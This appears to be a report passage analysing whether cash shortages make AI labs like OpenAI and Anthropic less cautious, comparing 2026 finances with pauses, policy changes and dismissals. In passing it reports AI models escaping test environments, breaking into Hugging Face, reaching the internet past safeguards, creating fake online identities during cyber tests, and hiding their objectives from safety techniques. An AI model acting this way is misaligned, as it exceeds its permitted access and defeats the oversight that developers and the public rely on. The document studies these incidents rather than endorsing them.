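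Regional partners of large airlines in bankruptcy did have fatal crashes. In January 2003, an Air Midwest aircraft flying under the US Airways name crashed in Charlotte, killing 21 people. The NTSB found that mechanics had adjusted its elevator controls incorrectly and that the aircraft was tail-heavy. US Airways was bankrupt, but Air Midwest was not. In August 2006, a Comair aircraft crashed in Kentucky, killing 49. Comair belonged to Delta and was in bankruptcy with it, but the NTSB blamed the pilots, who had tried to take off from the wrong runway. Counting only the large airlines' own flights therefore makes the safety record look better than it was for passengers who had bought tickets from them.

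Even the part of the record without fatal crashes proves little, because such crashes are so rare. If the large airlines made five million flights while in bankruptcy and normally had one fatal crash per ten million flights, they would have a 61% chance of having no fatal crashes. If bankruptcy doubled the risk, the chance would still be 37%.

These airlines also had advantages that OceanGate lacked. The FAA supervised them, unions represented their pilots and mechanics, and courts held off their creditors while they reorganized. They are a better guide to a large, regulated company under court protection than to a small one that is weeks from missing its payroll. A fairer comparison with OceanGate would be other small operators of risky equipment that ran low on cash but had no accident. Researchers would need these operators' inspection records and internal warnings, which companies seldom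 publish when nothing has gone wrong.

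## AI labs under financial pressure

AI labs publish more about their safety decisions than most companies that run short of money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have written policies on when to hold a model back, and both delayed some work for safety reasons in 2026. Their finances also became easier to study that year, because Anthropic sold shares to the public and reporters obtained many of OpenAI's figures. Two labs and one year are too few for statistics, but enough to check the simple prediction that the lab with less money will be less willing to delay work for safety.

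A lab with a new model faces much the same choice as the battery company. It can release the model now, or it can spend longer on tests and safeguards while it pays for staff and computing and rivals try to win its customers. If managers thought a delay might bankrupt the lab, they might cut the tests short, knowingly accept more danger, or find reasons to discount a bad result.

### How close each lab is to running out of money

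OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, roughly 80% above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, although it also expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion that year.

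The company has also had trouble raising more. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that investors sent it $11 billion on November 6, part of a round that could reach $20 billion. In early December OpenAI was still trying to complete the round and had given investors more time. At $45 billion a year, $20 billion would last a little over five months, and $11 billion less than three. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because the major credit rating agencies have not rated it.

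OpenAI is not necessarily months from failure, though. It raised $122 billion in March, which would cover more than two and a half years of spending at this rate if all the money arrived at once. It could also sell shares at a lower price. Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it now seeks. Raising $45 billion at $1.25 trillion would reduce existing owners' share of the company by less than 4%, and raising it at half that valuation would reduce their share by about 7%. OpenAI would fail only if investors stopped buying at almost any price. So far, it has clearly missed a target, but the evidence that its survival is in danger is weaker.

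Anthropic has much more money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November it listed its shares and received about $91.6 billion from the public and $26.0 billion from a group of technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). The total is about $264 billion, before fees and spending since September.

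Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter was an accounting charge that used no cash. Its operating loss was $567 million, and it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so at that rate it would not run out of cash.

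OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to spend far more than they have. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Nolan puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing. The table compares these sums with what the labs earn.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
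| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Money received in November | $11 billion | $117.6 billion |
| Spending commitments | $750 billion | $895.4 billion |
| Years of revenue needed to pay for them, at the third-quarter rate | 19 | 13 |

Neither lab can keep these promises unless it grows very quickly. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power in advance and its revenue growth then came a year later than expected. That month he also spoke of the "pressure to survive economically".

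Suppose a lab agrees to pay $100 billion for computing in 2028 because it expects $120 billion of revenue that year, double its 2027 revenue. If the growth comes a year late, the lab will take in only $60 billion and be $40 billion short before paying wages. A lab with large reserves could cover the gap for a while, but one that needs new investors every few months might not be able to.

Managers can feel survival pressure even at a lab with plenty of cash, because they are thinking about bills due in two or three years. A runway calculated from this year's spending would not reflect those bills.

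### What a delay costs

At its present rate, OpenAI would use about $11 billion during a three-month delay, nearly all the money that investors sent it on November 6. It would spend most of that even if it released its model on time, so the cost of the delay is mainly the revenue that a better model would have brought in.

OpenAI's own forecast gives a rough upper figure for that revenue. Suppose its revenue triples in a year through steady growth, and all of this growth depends on a model that arrives *t* years late. Then

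lost revenue in 2027 = $105 billion × (1 − 3^(−*t*))

| Length of delay | Cash used at $45 billion a year | Revenue lost if all growth slips |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $5.2 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Three months | $11.3 billion | $25.2 billion |
| Six months | $22.5 billion | $44.4 billion |

If OpenAI's costs stayed the same, delaying a new model by three months could raise its 2027 cash burn from $40 billion to about $65 billion, which is more than three times what it is now struggling to raise. The actual increase would probably be much smaller, because existing models would still bring in revenue, some of the growth comes from products that don't need a new model, and serving fewer customers takes fewer computers.

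Anthropic can bear the cost of a six-week delay more easily. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth had come six weeks later, its third-quarter revenue would have been nearly $3 billion lower, a loss of about 1% of the cash and credit it had after its listing. In the battery example, the owners became much more willing to accept an accident as their chance of surviving the wait fell. A six-week wait hardly changes Anthropic's chance of survival, so by the same reasoning, it should hardly change how much danger its owners accept.

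A delay also costs less before training than after. A lab that has finished a model has already paid for it and must wait to earn the money back, while a lab that postpones training may be able to use the computers for its customers in the meantime. Anthropic attributed its operating loss primarily to computing power it had bought at short notice and high prices, so postponing a training run might let it buy less.

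#### Losing customers to a rival

New models seem to affect revenue. Deutscher reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched a new model in June, though he also credited its coding tools and office software. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's third quarter was weaker partly because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally low in those months.

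A delay can cost a lab less than its share of revenue from new models suggests. Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter, 80% of it from models less than six months old. If its next model is three months late, most of those customers will probably keep paying for the one they have. If a tenth of them leave for a rival, the lab loses about $1.4 billion a quarter. If the rival has just released a much better model and half of them leave, the lab loses $6.8 billion a quarter.

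How much a lab loses by waiting depends heavily on what other labs do. When Amodei announced a delay of his own, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab three months ahead would give up almost half its lead by waiting six weeks.

These figures also leave out what a delay might save. If a model helped somebody carry out a large cyberattack, its developer could lose customers and staff and face lawsuits. The attack could also frighten investors, which would be most dangerous for a lab that needs their money to pay next quarter's bills.

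### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities in its models, but it "dialed back that language" in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the new policy as replacing this commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against.

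Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." He argued that the world is no safer if one careful company stops and the others don't. Time reported that the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

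OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a similar clause. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

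Kaplan's argument is reasonable for some dangers. If criminals can already use a rival's model to help with a cyberattack, withholding a similar model protects few people. The argument is weaker for dangers that grow with each additional system. If every lab's AI agents have the same small chance of breaking out of a test and attacking other computers, a fifth lab that runs such agents adds as much risk as the first.

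These clauses could also spread one lab's money troubles to the others. Suppose three labs each test a new model for eight weeks, and the poorest cuts its tests to two weeks because it is running out of cash. The other two have plenty of money but also cut their tests to avoid falling behind. A researcher who compared the three labs would find no link between money and testing, even though one lab's shortage of money had caused all the cuts.

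A clause about rivals can also give a lab a respectable explanation for a decision it made for money. One check is whether the lab relies on the clause only when it needs revenue, or also when its finances are comfortable and its rivals are behaving the same way.

### Money and conduct in 2026

The next table sets the main decisions of 2026 beside what is known about each lab's finances at the time.

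| Month | Lab | Finances | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Had just raised $30 billion | Loosened its commitment to pause |
| August | OpenAI | Burning cash, but had raised $122 billion in March | Paused parts of its work on Astra |
| August | Anthropic | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter | Concluded that it did not need to pause |
| September | OpenAI | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the quarter | Delayed training its most powerful models |
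| October | OpenAI | Would soon receive $11 billion of a $20 billion round | Dismissed three safety researchers |
| November | Anthropic | Had received $117.6 billion ten days earlier | Delayed training and paused general releases |
| November | OpenAI | Still trying to complete its round | Proposed limits for the whole industry |

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack danger in its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It paused only some of the work and said it would eventually release the model. Days earlier, Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards.

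Both labs released new models in September, so neither stopped selling. But OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported, the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a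 letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its software for detecting attempted misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work.

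The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

#### The poorer lab was not the more reckless

Most of these cases don't fit the simple prediction that financial pressure makes labs less cautious. Anthropic loosened its rule just after gaining $30 billion, and in August the lab that was losing money paused while the profitable one did not. Only Anthropic's delay in November, when it had new money in the bank, fits the prediction.

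But the record is a weak test of what a lab would do when close to failure, because neither lab was clearly in that position. OpenAI had raised $122 billion five months before it paused its work on Astra, and a short pause in part of its work would have cost little of that. The same decision with four months of cash left would be much better evidence that survival pressure doesn't make a lab reckless.

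Anthropic's change of policy is also a different sort of evidence from a release, because a looser rule only allows a company to take a risk later, which it may never do. Anthropic delayed its training in November even though it had dropped its commitment to pause. The old rule would have been most useful in a year when Anthropic was short of money and wanted to ignore the rule. By dropping it while the company was rich, Anthropic may have lost some protection against decisions by its future managers.

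Public decisions are also a biased sample, because a lab has much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it skipped a week of tests. If OpenAI or Anthropic had cut a test short to save money in 2026, the table probably wouldn't include it.

### Other reasons to wait or to hurry

Competition explains Anthropic's change of policy better than a shortage of money does, since Kaplan gave rivals as the reason and the company had just raised $30 billion. It explains less well why Anthropic continued in August after OpenAI paused. If rivals were all that kept Anthropic from pausing, OpenAI's pause should have made it easier to follow. But Anthropic may have been thinking of Google or Chinese labs, or it may sincerely have thought its safeguards were enough.

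The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Axios reports that most came from an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and two involved an OpenAI model. Without the number of tests run on each model, these counts are weak evidence of which lab's models are more dangerous. Still, they suggest that Anthropic did not avoid a pause simply because its models behaved better.

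A lab's response to a proposal to slow every lab down can help show whether it is more afraid of rivals or of running out of money. A shared limit would protect OpenAI from losing customers to a faster competitor, but OpenAI would still have to pay for its computers during the slowdown. If its managers were mainly afraid of running out of cash, they should have been wary of such a limit unless it also let them spend less on training. Their support for limits therefore fits worry about competition somewhat better. That support is weaker evidence than a pause would be, because supporting a limit that doesn't exist yet requires no sacrifice.

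Some critics are suspicious when the leading lab calls for a slowdown, because a slowdown could preserve its advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. But Karpf also noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably, and they would have had good reason to object if they thought a slowdown would keep Anthropic ahead.

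#### Governments, staff and reputation

The prospect of regulation may explain the timing of both November statements. Control of Congress was about to change, and pressure for new restrictions was growing, as Lotz notes. A company that expects a law has a reason to propose one it can accept, whatever its finances. If this were the main motive, the labs should lose interest in voluntary limits once they know what the law requires.

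In a dispute with the US government, Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use and lost customers, which makes it hard to argue that the company would give up every safeguard for money. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, the same month Anthropic loosened its pause commitment, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

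Amodei (2026) made the broader claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not. The February record supports Mowshowitz's description, since Anthropic gave way on one commitment and held to another within the same few weeks.

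A good reputation for safety can also help a lab recruit and keep staff. Amodei wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. At OpenAI, several people who had led work on ethics and safety left in 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause in August. If he is right, OpenAI might have lost more by continuing than by waiting. A lab that needs both cash and scarce researchers may therefore become more careful, because it can't afford to replace those who would resign.

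This explanation predicts that a lab will be more careful about things its researchers can see and care about, such as releasing a model with known faults, than about matters only a few people know about. One could test this by checking whether OpenAI decided to pause before or after its staff threatened to leave.

#### Preparing to sell shares

A coming stock market listing could make a lab more or less careful about safety. Before a sale, the owners have reason to avoid a scandal, but they also gain from fast growth and from keeping quiet about problems that the new shareholders will inherit, as at Akorn. Axios cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

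Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus in October and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it did so a month later, ten days after the share sale closed.

Managers may have chosen the delay because the new money made it affordable. They may also have felt freer to announce one once investors had paid, or changed their minds because of what they learned in November. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Knowing when managers made the decision would help to distinguish these explanations. If they decided before the listing and announced the delay afterwards, the sale may have affected the announcement more than the decision.

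OpenAI also plans to list its shares, which will provide a useful comparison. If it becomes more willing to delay after raising the money, and its rivals and the law have not changed, that would be better evidence than any so far that money affects these decisions.

### What would distinguish the mechanisms

The theories and models of survival pressure make different predictions about a lab that is running out of money. Few of these predictions can be tested with public information, but most describe behavior that would leave traces in the lab's internal records.

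| Mechanism | Prediction for a lab short of cash | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money for safety | Fewer tests and safety staff | Testing recovers soon after new money arrives |
| Gambling to avoid a loss | Riskier releases | Managers who already count on next year's forecast revenue gamble more than equally poor managers who don't |
| Reaching a target | Shorter tests when a release would close the gap | Tests shorten just before a revenue or funding deadline, and not when the target is out of reach |
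| Threat rigidity | Fewer people decide, using less information | Testers and outside evaluators lose influence as the money runs down |
| Limited liability | Managers knowingly accept more danger | Their estimates stay the same, but the highest danger they accept rises |
| Fear of ruin | More care over anything that could destroy the lab | Managers guard against accidents that would bankrupt them more than against harm that others would pay for |
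| Wishful reading of evidence | Lower estimates of danger | Outsiders who see the same results, but not the lab's name or finances, estimate more danger |

Staffing gives an early hint about the first of these. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work before its listing, and more than 100 others were moving afterwards. That fits the idea that money pays for safety, but a company can also move staff because it has become more worried. Uber could afford a separate safety division for its self-driving unit but didn't have one before the unit's fatal crash, so money alone doesn't produce safety staff. Researchers would learn more from the hours people spent testing each model, month by month, at both labs.

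Missed financial targets may currently matter more than threats to survival. OpenAI is spending cash much faster than it forecast and is trying to complete a funding round while investors hesitate. A new model that impressed them could help it do so, much as a small saving can help an airline reach a profit target it would otherwise narrowly miss. Researchers could check whether this pressure shortens testing by comparing how long OpenAI tested models released shortly before a funding deadline with how long it tested similarly capable models released at other times.

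#### Dismissals and rigidity

The October dismissals at OpenAI may not be an example of threat rigidity, the tendency of a threatened organization to take in less information. By the three researchers' account, the company punished people for talking to an outside evaluator. OpenAI's account is that it enforced confidentiality rules, which a rich company would also do. Neither account includes money as a factor, and companies can get rid of critics long before they run short of cash, as OceanGate did.

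OpenAI's pause also doesn't fit rigidity well, because an organization falling back on its usual routine would have released Astra as it had released earlier models. Axios thought the pause might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Finding out whether decisions are becoming more rigid would require knowing who could stop a release at the beginning and end of the year, and whether anyone did. Evaluators working inside the lab, which Anthropic has begun to allow, could record this.

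According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to release a model. They could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the wealth of staff who own shares. If shareholders influence safety this way, Anthropic should become less willing to delay a release after its share price falls, even when it has enough cash to pay its bills.

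#### Harm that no lab could pay for

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for any insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover. An accident that did $5 trillion of damage would cost more than three times what either company is worth. Shavell's judgment-proof problem would then apply to both labs, because their owners could leave most of the cost to other people. Anthropic's $264 billion would do little to change that.

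The labs' incentives differ more for mid-sized accidents. If a cyberattack did $100 billion of damage and a court held the developer responsible, Anthropic could pay and would bear the loss, while OpenAI might have to find new investors or go bankrupt. The theory that limited liability weakens caution therefore predicts that OpenAI should be less careful than Anthropic about such damage, and that the two should be about equally careless about anything much larger. Requiring both labs to insure the first $100 billion would test this, because it should change OpenAI's behaviour more than Anthropic's.

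Borrowing would make limited liability more important. Both labs plan to fund their growth with debt, according to Dina. The effect on safety would also depend on the terms of the loans. A requirement to reach a certain revenue by June could make a lab's managers release a model in May, while a requirement to avoid serious security incidents would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows yet which of these lenders will ask for.

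#### How managers read a bad result

AI safety tests leave a lot of room for optimistic interpretation, because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognized the test. Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". Managers who need a release to pay next year's bills would much prefer to believe that the model is safe.

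The wording of a safety rule can limit the effect of financial pressure. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a critical danger. Suppose a lab's testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the critical threshold. A rule that blocks release unless they can rule out the danger would delay the model, but a rule that blocks release only if the danger is more likely than not would let it go ahead. A lab short of money could therefore reduce its delays by changing the burden of proof, without asking anyone to change an estimate.

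OpenAI was rewriting its framework when it announced the pause. It had good reasons to update the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But Silicon Valley Bank's managers could also give a reason for changing their assumptions after a bad result. One test is whether OpenAI's new framework would still have slowed Astra. If it would not, outsiders should want to know whether the old threshold was mistaken or just expensive.

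Some failures in testing have been near misses, and so far the labs seem to have taken them seriously. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A source told Axios that this incident started a broader change in how the labs think about safety. OpenAI, which was losing billions at the time, responded with pauses in August and September.

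That is some evidence against wishful thinking, but the pauses cost little compared with what OpenAI had raised in March. A harder case would be a doubtful test result a week before the company had to close a funding round.
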